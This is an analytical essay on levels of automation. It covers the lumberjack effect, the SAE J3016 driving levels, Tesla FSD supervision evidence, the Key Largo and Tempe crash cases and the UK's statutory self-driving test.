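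An experiment with only eight crews can miss a real effect, so Jamieson and Skraaning repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios in the same series, which should have given them a good chance of finding a difference. They still found nothing close to a significant effect on response time or task performance. They could have missed a small impairment, but they probably would have detected a collapse in the crews' ability to respond.

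The missing measure of routine performance matters mainly for the other half of the lumberjack effect, because without it nobody can tell whether these crews gained anything from automation while all went well. An earlier simulator experiment gives limited evidence on this. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, that automated procedures had made routine work more efficient without affecting situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

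The operators' own reports support the other side. With more automation, they said the system was harder to work with and felt more out of touch with what was happening. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this might reflect dislike of unfamiliar software. Alternatively, the operators may have noticed a problem and worked harder to make up for it, in which case their performance could stay the same while their margin for error shrank.

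### Why experts might escape the effect

Professionals can also have trouble taking over from automation. Endsley cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that 58% of them involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The Boeing 747 that fell towards the Pacific after its autopilot had masked the effects of a failing engine is a case of this kind. But accident reviews leave out flights on which the crew took over smoothly, so they cannot show how the risk changes between levels of automation.

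More broadly, Endsley defended the lumberjack effect as a matter of probability. More automation makes trouble more likely, but other conditions also affect the risk. People lose track more easily when other tasks compete for their attention, and less easily when a display shows clearly what the automation is doing. Endsley suggested that the reactor crews might have avoided the effect because they were working through a checklist without competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson rejected this description, because the crews had to deal with several problems at once. They also objected that the effect's supporters had made the same prediction for every setting and could not add exceptions afterwards.

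This defence makes a fixed boundary harder to find, whoever is right about the reactor crews. If a better display or a quieter shift can remove the drawbacks of a given level, then the level alone doesn't determine whether a person can take over, and the same system could be safe to supervise on one day but not on another.

It is also hard to decide what level a real workplace is at. Jamieson and Skraaning describe an attempt to check the levels that a team of experts had assigned to six realistic reactor scenarios. They counted how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much work people did in place of the devices. Depending on how they combined these numbers, they could give a scenario almost any level. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the level in advance, but in a power station dozens of devices switch on and off while people do other things. *Levels of automation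 in human factors models for automation design*, another article by Jamieson and Skraaning from the same year, questions whether such frameworks are useful to designers of highly automated systems.

Wickens and colleagues concluded more cautiously that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work. That seems right, because the reactor experiment is good evidence against a large, universal loss of ability but weak evidence against a smaller one that depends on circumstances.

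### Failing to notice

A person can also fail to take over because they don't realise they need to. Tatasciore and colleagues examined this in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), using a simulated submarine task. Participants tracked nearby vessels, classified them, marked where each would come closest and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, one received recommendations, and one had automation that carried out the actions itself. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify vessels.

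Many people whose automation acted for them did not notice its mistakes, and so did not know they should take over. They were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had never had automation, but their performance showed no general loss when they returned to doing the task by hand.

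Here the extra difficulty appeared between recommending an action and carrying it out, whereas in the 2014 meta-analysis it appeared between analysing information and recommending an action. The difference may come from the tasks or from what the researchers measured. If noticing a problem and solving it by hand become harder at different levels of automation, then there are at least two levels at which people could be said to lose the ability to take over.

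In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied workload and trust. Both could affect how closely people watch a system before it fails, but neither measures how well they take over from it.

### Taking over and deciding

Return-to-manual performance measures what a person can do once the machine is gone, so even a well-established boundary of this kind would show only where people become worse at resuming a task. It would not show where the machine decides, because effective autonomy concerns whose judgement settles the outcome while the machine is still running.

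Return-to-manual performance can be a poor measure of whether a person is in charge. An engineer who uses software to calculate the stresses in a bridge might need weeks to do it by hand, but could still reject an implausible result. In advanced chess, programs had taken over most of the playing by 2007, yet a grandmaster whose program crashed could still have played a strong game alone. Measuring return-to-manual performance would make the engineer look dependent and the grandmaster look in charge, when roughly the opposite is true.

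Some of the 18 experiments recorded people following wrong advice, which is a better sign of effective autonomy. But the 2014 team grouped these mistakes with missed warnings and questionnaire answers as signs of poor situation awareness, so the average of −.29 doesn't show how often people followed wrong advice at each degree of automation.

All 18 experiments also predate today's AI models. According to the 2014 boundary, a doctor should find it easier to manage without an assistant that only summarises a patient's records than without one that also recommends a treatment. Researchers would need a separate test of whether the assistant was in effect making the decision, such as planting a mistake in its work and seeing whether the doctor caught it. A doctor who caught the mistake might still be slow when working alone, and one who missed it might be capable without the assistant.

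## What do the SAE driving levels classify?

The SAE driving levels describe the role a person should have while a car's automation is running, whereas experiments on automation measure how well people cope when they have to take over. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE first published it in January 2014, largely adopting an earlier set of levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding Level 5 at the top. The April 2021 edition, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is still current. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project entry from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

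The levels are used well beyond engineering. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, pointed out that the US road safety regulator had adopted them as its own categories. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that carmakers use them in advertising and internal planning, and that policymakers use them to explain automation to the public.

### What counts as driving

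J3016 divides driving into three kinds of activity: strategic, such as deciding whether, when and where to travel; tactical, such as overtaking a lorry; and operational, such as correcting a slight drift within a lane. The dynamic driving task includes only the tactical and operational activities, which are steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling.

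A system counts as driving automation only if it does some of this work on a sustained basis. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify, because it holds a speed without responding to the traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify either, because it intervenes only for a moment. A car with only these features is therefore at Level 0. Yet an emergency brake can override the driver when a crash is imminent, which would put it at about level 7 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, since it acts first and the driver finds out afterwards. The SAE levels classify how much of the continuous work a machine does, which can be very different from how decisive its actions are.

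"Fallback" means that when the system fails or can no longer operate in the conditions, someone or something must either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a manufacturer designed the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

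### Five questions, six levels

Five yes-or-no questions determine the level:

1. Does the system control either steering or speed? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also watch for objects and events and respond to them? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, Level 5.

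| Level | Name | Role of the person in the driver's seat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | A car with only an emergency brake |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, supervising | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver, supervising | Steering and speed control on a motorway |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Fallback-ready user | A system that drives in motorway traffic jams |
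| 4 | High driving automation | Passenger | A car that parks itself after its user gets out |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Passenger | A car that can drive wherever a typical driver could |

An SAE level applies to the driving feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. It might use a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam, a Level 2 feature when the road clears and a Level 4 feature to park itself.

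The fifth question concerns the road and the weather, while the others concern the division of work. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build, despite its lower level. Waymo's cars are also at Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, discusses why Level 5 remains so hard to reach. Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait in a blizzard if a human driver would have to do the same.

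### From watching to waiting

The main division in J3016 is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above.

A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without help, but it cannot recognise some events. The driver therefore has to supervise by watching the road and the system, and correcting the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the system performs the whole dynamic driving task. The person becomes a fallback-ready user, who no longer has to supervise but must remain able to drive and receptive to a request to take over.

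Being receptive is less demanding than monitoring. People notice a ringing telephone without watching it. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls sharply to the left, a fallback-ready user should feel it and take over, even without a request, but nobody expects the user to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror. After most requests, a Level 3 system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds, which gives the user some time to respond.

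The line between Levels 2 and 3 marks a change in who has to notice that something is wrong. At Level 2 the driver watches for the system's mistakes, while at Level 3 the system has to detect whether it can handle the situation and when it needs a person. This matters because if the system makes a mistake and doesn't detect it, there may be nobody watching. The Sheridan–Verplank scale draws a different line between its levels 5 and 6, where the system starts to act unless a person objects. A Level 2 car already steers without asking, so permission isn't what separates it from Level 3.

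If the line depends on who can overrule whom, it falls at Level 4, one level after the person stops supervising. A Level 3 system must hand over control immediately when the user asks, but a system at Level 4 or 5 may delay. For example, a car in a fast convoy with small gaps could keep control until it had left the convoy, since a person might not be able to drive safely there. Some vehicles at these levels have no steering wheel or pedals, and a passenger may have only an emergency stop lever.

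### If nobody takes over

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the 1978 scale, argued that Level 3 relies too heavily on a person to respond. Inagaki (2018) presented the argument in a lecture, *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for, and whom is it for?"). A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres in ten seconds. In that time, someone who has not been watching the road must work out what is happening and take over. Even professionals can fail at this. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after the aircraft's airspeed readings disagreed, and the aircraft crashed after the pilots responded wrongly.

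In J3016, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after asking the user to take over. If the user is asleep or confused, the car may then have no driver. Inagaki and Sheridan used the older scale to devise three alternatives to simply asking the user to take over. One is level 6.5, a later addition to the scale, at which a machine acts and informs the person at the same time.

| Type of request | What the system tells the person | If the person does not respond |
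|---|---|---|
| Basic | Take over within a set time | The system switches off and nobody is driving |
| Level 5 | Take over, and the system will switch off once you have | The system keeps control and tries to reach a safe stop |
| Level 6 | Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off and nobody is driving |
| Level 6.5 | Take over now, because the system is switching off | The system switches off almost at once and nobody is driving |

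At level 6, a person who doesn't feel able to drive can refuse to take over, and the system then tries to reach a safe stop. With the basic request, the person can only ignore it and hope for a safe outcome.

A little algebra shows which request is best. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over, *a* the benefit if they do, *b* the benefit if the system handles the situation itself, and *c* the cost of having nobody in control. The expected values are:

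Basic request: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Level 5 request: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The level 5 request is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the person might not respond. If people refuse with probability *v* at level 6, that request is better than the basic one by *v*(*b* + *c*), the value of the right to refuse. Level 6.5 comes last because it leaves people the least time. The order from best to worst is therefore level 5, level 6, basic and level 6.5.

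This assumes that people take over equally often whichever of the first three requests they receive. Drivers who know the car will respond if they don't might take over less often. If their probability of taking over fell from *p* to *q*, the level 5 request would lose (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*) of its advantage. Suppose a takeover is worth *a* = 10, the system's response is worth *b* = 5, having nobody in control is worth −100, and 90% of people respond to the basic request. The advantage starts at 10.5 and would fall by only 4.5 even if nobody responded to the level 5 request. The result would change only if the system's response were much worse than a person's, for instance because it stopped the car in a fast lane.

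That possibility is the weak point of the argument. Manufacturers build a Level 3 system when they can't guarantee that it will always reach a safe stop. It may be able to stop safely when there is a clear hard shoulder, for example, but not otherwise. If it could stop safely whenever necessary, it would be Level 4 by definition. Inagaki and Sheridan are in effect telling manufacturers to build a more capable system, and Inagaki accepted this implication, concluding that Level 3 was not worth pursuing.

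Inagaki also thought that a level was missing. The 2014 edition had one at which the system asked the person to take over and kept driving if they didn't, but in the 2016 edition the highest levels no longer relied on a request. According to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, the chief revisions in 2021 included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The current text largely covers the missing case. A Level 4 motorway system may alert its user to resume driving near the end of the motorway and, if the user is asleep, it stops safely by itself. SAE doesn't call the alert a "request to intervene", because safety doesn't depend on the user's response.

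The current text is weaker on what happens when a Level 3 user doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on, but SAE International treats this as a function of the vehicle rather than of the automated driving system, and excludes it from the classification. A car that stops when its user fails to respond and one that carries on with nobody in control could therefore both be Level 3.

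### Assigned by intention

According to section 8.2 of J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns them based on what it designed the feature to do and what role it intends the user to have. SAE International adds that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a system's level.

The system's design also determines the person's role. A fallback-ready user who falls asleep in the driver's seat can't respond to a request to intervene, but under J3016 they are still the fallback-ready user. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 during road tests, even while a test driver supervises it constantly and intervenes when necessary.

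It is sensible to define the levels by fixed roles. A test can show that a system fails on a certain road, but no number of tests can show that it will handle every event it might meet. A fixed role is also better for telling people what they ought to do. If the level depended on what people actually did, a Level 3 car would become Level 4 when its driver fell asleep, and the duty to stay awake would disappear just when the driver had neglected it.

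The SAE levels are much less useful for finding out who is really making the decisions. Suppose two manufacturers sell the same car with the same software and alerts. One tells its customers to watch the road at all times, and the other tells them they may read until the car alerts them. The first car is Level 2 and the second is Level 3, although they would behave identically on the road. The first car stays at Level 2 even if its drivers read anyway.

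The market has moved some way towards this example. Huang (2026) reported in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems, which mimic Level 3 performance. The driver still has to supervise such a system, however rarely it makes a mistake. Whether drivers do so, and whom courts blame when they don't, are separate questions.

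Canellas and Haga object that the design-intent rule adds to the driver's burden. A driver has to know which of several features is running and what its manufacturer intended, and may not be able to tell either from how the car moves. More broadly, they complain that the levels describe who does what rather than how to work with the machine, which is what a driver needs to know.

### Names that look like ranks

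In section 8.3, SAE International calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, which means the numbers name the levels without ranking them, like the numbers on footballers' shirts. Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or to arrive later. SAE also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5.

The shirt comparison is limited because the levels do have an order in one respect. Up to Level 4, each step gives the machine more of the work and takes none away, which is not true of Endsley and Kaber's scale. Level 5 then removes the limits on where the machine can work. A law about who has to watch the road can therefore reasonably apply to "Level 3 and above", and some US states have defined autonomous vehicles in roughly this way. Using the same numbers to rank danger or skill would be a mistake, as the airport shuttle example shows.

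Many people read the levels as ranks. Kim and colleagues cite the label "Level 2+", which suggests that a car is nearly at Level 3, although its driver has the same duties as in any other Level 2 car. Their evidence comes mainly from one workshop with seven experts, plus a selection of advertisements, news reports and owners' manuals. This is too little to show how common the misreading is, but the advertisements do show that companies encourage it. Kim and colleagues propose describing what a system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. Inagaki suggested the smaller change of calling the levels "modes".

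The best defence of J3016 is that its purpose was to give experts a shared vocabulary, because engineers have to agree on terms before they can argue about whether a design is safe. Section 8.1 describes it as a convention, which imposes no requirements and doesn't imply that any system is safe or unsafe. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a history published by SAE, describes how J3016 began with common technical terms and expanded to cover human roles, and later fleets and remote assistance. On this view, it is unfair to criticise J3016 for being unable to verify who is in charge, since it was meant to define terms.

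SAE did not write J3016 as a test, so it is wrong to criticize it as a bad one. Complaints about confusion are harder to answer. SAE's stated aims include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide what a rule should cover, and it wanted the document to be useful in the media and public debate. Eight years after the first edition, the carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2022) wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and the levels above it, which is the distinction the vocabulary most needs to make clear.

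### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

J3016 does not use "autonomous" for any level and gives several reasons in section 7.1.1. In robotics and AI research, the word meant the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People later used it loosely to mean "automated", and some applied it to every level while others applied it only to Level 5. The word also does not show whether a car relies on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. In law, autonomy means self-government, and SAE International says that even the most advanced systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

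The point about algorithms is weak because it would apply to any computer program, whatever the program decided. The point about obedience is more important, and it follows from the definition of the driving task. At Level 5, the highest level, the user enters a destination and the car does all the driving, including deciding when to overtake, how fast to go and whether to brake for a dog. The user delegates the means but still chooses the end, and no SAE level describes a car that picks its own destination.

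On an ordinary journey, this leaves the person with real control, because "the airport" is a precise goal and a passenger can easily tell whether the car has reached it.

A human judgement can also decide what the car does without changing its level. Suppose a driverless Level 4 car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car remains at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving.

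The SAE levels also leave out a machine's judgement about where to go. A driver who obeys a navigation app at every junction, in a car with no driving automation, is at Level 0. SAE International recognises that software may also choose the times, routes and destinations of a driverless fleet, but describes this as serving purposes that the fleet's dispatcher has defined. Those purposes can be very broad. A taxi company might tell its software to earn as much as possible and let it decide which districts to serve, when to serve them and which passengers to turn down. The software would then have effective autonomy over who could get a taxi, but the company's cars would be at Level 4, the same level as a campus shuttle that follows a route drawn by a person.

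## Do the SAE levels match how people drive and how courts assign blame?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets. It is Level 2, so the person behind the wheel is the driver for the whole journey and has to watch the road. Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, is also Level 2 and mostly keeps the car in its lane at a suitable speed.

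Tesla (2026) counted 0.85 million active FSD subscriptions in early 2025. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on the company's results, put the number at 1.74 million by the end of September 2026. More than three quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription. These figures measure how many people pay for the software, but not how often they use it or how closely they watch it.

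Tesla is clear about the level when it writes to investors and regulators. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". In February 2026 the company told California's utilities regulator that its Robotaxi cars there used a Level 2 system, which by definition needs a licensed driver at the wheel, according to an article quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). Yet Tesla's Robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September, as 苏 reported, and the service in Austin began using the purpose-built Cybercab that month. A passenger who books a "Robotaxi" can't tell from the name whether a person is supposed to be driving.

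### Where the 95% and the 43 come from

Two figures about FSD circulated widely in the summer of 2026, and both are weaker than the headlines suggest.

TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) bases its headline figure on one driver's estimate. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he relied on the system about 95% of the time, which is a share of time rather than of trips. His estimate shows that such heavy use is possible, but not how common it is.

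Hashimi's Uber driver score may be more revealing. Uber's app scores drivers on things like braking and acceleration, and his score rose from 70% to 98% with the Model Y doing much of the driving. Uber counts the software's smooth braking as his. A driver who supervised FSD attentively and one who never looked up would presumably get much the same score until something went wrong.

The other figure, 43, is the number of videos NBC News found of Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep. The office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) that the videos "appear to show" people asleep in moving Teslas, and that 17 of them were posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi had cited the videos in a letter to the US transportation secretary. The headline of Popa (2026), *Lawmaker demands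 federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, omits "appear", though the article itself says "asleep or otherwise distracted".

The 43 videos don't establish how often people sleep while the car drives. Some people may have been pretending, and most people who fall asleep in a car don't post a video of it, so the true number could be much higher or somewhat lower. What owners say and do about the safeguards is better evidence. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching, and Popa reports that owners defeat it with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Owners who prop up a photograph know they are supposed to be supervising. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

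After a software update, some Teslas reportedly began to display "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla how it reconciled this kind of prompt with owner's manuals that require an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. A drowsy person may well be safer with FSD on than off for the next minute. But Level 2 systems depend on the driver to supervise them, and the message recommends FSD to drivers when drowsiness makes them worse at supervising.

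NHTSA had concluded in an earlier investigation that Autopilot took substantial control of the car without doing enough to keep drivers engaged. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve their attention checks. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) lists two current investigations of FSD. One covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility. The other covers 2.9 million and began with more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

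### Approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation for systems that assist a driver. According to Popa, the approval followed 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching the system on. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request. Other EU countries can accept the Dutch certificate without repeating the tests, and by mid-September Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so. Croatia, Czechia and Slovakia brought the total to nine countries by the time of Tesla's October results.

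Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which describes Level 2 far better than the old name. EU-wide approval is still undecided. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) expected that member states might vote on it as early as 15 December.

By October Tesla counted more than 100,000 European users and 160 million kilometres, or about 1,600 kilometres each. Suppose the system made a dangerous mistake an average of once every 10,000 kilometres. About 85% of people who had driven the average distance would never have seen one. They would have concluded from experience that watching is a waste of time, although a car that made such mistakes would be far more dangerous than a human driver. As mistakes become rarer, it becomes harder for drivers to learn from experience why Level 2 needs a supervisor.

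### What drivers do when the car steers

Controlled studies show less dramatic effects than the videos. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared manual driving with Level 2. They expressed each difference as a standardised mean change, which divides the average difference by the spread of the scores so that one analysis can combine seconds, heart rates and questionnaire answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Below, a positive number means more of the behaviour at Level 2.

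| Measure | Samples | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

The workload result suggests that supervising a Level 2 car is about as demanding as driving, which is surprising if one thinks of the car as taking over most of the work. Drivers rated manual driving as harder only when the researchers gave them a second task in both conditions.

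The change in where people look is the best-supported finding. It appeared for glances at the instrument panel and at other things away from the road, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. But its size varied considerably between studies, and a glance isn't necessarily dangerous. The concern in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices is single glances longer than two seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in that time.

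Evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as texting, is much weaker. The overall increase comes largely from three simulator samples, and on real roads the difference could easily be zero. There are also signs of publication bias, so the overall figure may be too high. Drivers might do other things more often in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, and less often than usual in a test car because an experimenter often sat with them.

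Some of the studies followed the same drivers for weeks or months, which should reveal whether people relax as they get used to a system. The results are mixed:

- Reagan and colleagues recorded ten drivers for four weeks, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Level 2 made no overall difference to other activities, but drivers handled their phones more later on, which they had not done at first.
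- Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, they looked away for longer in total, and their longest glances were longer, but their average glance was not. They were no more likely to do other things overall, though they browsed on their phones more.
- Dunn and colleagues had two groups. The 30 drivers in one looked away more at Level 2 and did more things that needed their eyes or hands. The 120 in the other did neither.
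- Cooper and colleagues studied 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found no difference between Level 2 and manual driving when they told people which to use. When people could choose for themselves, they did fewer other things than under either instruction.

Two shorter studies in the same review found more distraction at Level 2 among people who had already used such systems. This fits the idea that drivers grow complacent, but people who like to do other things while driving may be more likely to buy the technology. Following the same people over time avoids that problem, but 10 or 19 drivers are too few to show which explanation is right.

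In a 2024 IIHS study, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues lent 14 people a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel, and its warnings escalated if they didn't respond. They learned to respond early, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also learned to fit other activities around the reminders. By the car's measure they had become better supervisors, but a hand on the wheel, though easy to detect, is only loosely related to whether the driver is watching the road.

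None of this evidence covers FSD as it was in late 2026. Vasta and Biondi searched for studies up to May 2024, and many of the cars in those studies could do little more than follow a lane. If people watch less as a system makes fewer mistakes, the studies probably underestimate inattention with the newer software, but nobody has shown by how much. They do show that supervision declines gradually and varies between people using the same system. Some drivers fully perform the supervision that Level 2 requires, some perform part of it, and a few perform none.

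Knowing how driving automation fails doesn't guarantee that a person will supervise it well. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* reports that Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving car division, wrecked a Tesla on a residential street with FSD on and children in the back seat.

### A Level 2 car and a Level 4 prototype

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

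McGee settled with the victims. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, their case against the manufacturer, Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which stops Autopilot's cruise control from braking, and had accepted responsibility for watching the road. The victims' lawyers answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention and encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

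In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed roughly three quarters of the money awarded. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. Uber was developing the system to carry passengers without a driver on routes it had mapped in advance. That made the car a Level 4 prototype under J3016, even though it had a safety operator.

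The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber was relying on the operator to deal with emergencies, but Vasquez was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash.

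The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak safety procedures, poor oversight of its operators and doing too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had previously put two people in each test car. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against the company in 2019, and charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

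| | Key Largo, 2019 | Tempe, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot, on sale to the public | Uber's prototype |
| SAE level | 2 | 4, by intended design |
| The person's duty | To drive and supervise | To supervise a test |
| What the person was doing | Looking for a dropped phone | Looking at a phone |
| Outcome for the person | 67% of the fault, after settling | Criminal conviction and probation |
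| Outcome for the company | 33% of the fault, plus punitive damages | No prosecution; a settlement with the family |

The SAE level did not predict who was held responsible in either case. The manufacturer had to pay in the Level 2 case, although the human is the driver at that level. In Tempe, Vasquez, the human in the car, was convicted of a crime even though a Level 4 system needs no human driver. The duty to watch came from Vasquez's job and from Uber's testing arrangements, which are not part of the SAE level.

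The contrast comes partly from legal procedure. A civil jury in Florida can divide fault between several parties, while a criminal court decides whether one defendant committed an offence. Uber did pay a settlement, before anyone could apportion the blame. A person using Level 2 automation can also be treated just as harshly under criminal law. TechSpot reported a manslaughter charge against a Tesla driver whose car hit a house in Texas with FSD on. A single jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts.

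Even so, *Benavides* shows that a label that makes the driver responsible doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer. The jury could accept that McGee was the driver and still hold Tesla responsible for selling a system that made inattention likely and did little to prevent it. This is a more useful way to think about blame than the level, because it accounts for how people predictably behave, but it doesn't identify who was in control. Tesla's 33% is its share of the fault for a death, and that share might have been lower if the same steering software had come with a better attention monitor.

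### The British test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE levels. Section 1 sets a two-part "self-driving test". Someone must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, not an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

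The government can authorise a vehicle that passes, which shifts much of the responsibility away from the person inside. An authorised company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the feature still needs someone who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They must respond when the car prompts them to take over, but the car must also be able to deal safely with no response, which J3016 doesn't require at Level 3. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

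The Act has two advantages over a level that the manufacturer declares. First, the authorities must be satisfied that a car can drive itself, so the manufacturer's word isn't enough. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, but the Act requires only an acceptable standard of safety, at least that of careful and competent human drivers. Second, the monitoring clause depends on whether a person is monitoring, rather than on the role they were assigned.

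If a driver falls asleep in a Tesla with FSD on, the equipment is controlling the car and nobody is monitoring it, so on a literal reading of the Act's definition the car is travelling autonomously. It still isn't a self-driving car in law, because Tesla offers the feature for supervised use and no British minister has authorised it. The driver stays responsible, much as a sleeping user keeps their role in J3016. Falling asleep can therefore change whether the car counts as travelling autonomously under the Act, but not who is responsible for it.

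Monitoring is also hard to verify from outside. A camera can show that a driver's eyes are open and on the road, but it can't show whether the driver is watching "with a view to" stepping in. That depends on what the driver is thinking, and a daydreaming driver looks much like an attentive one.

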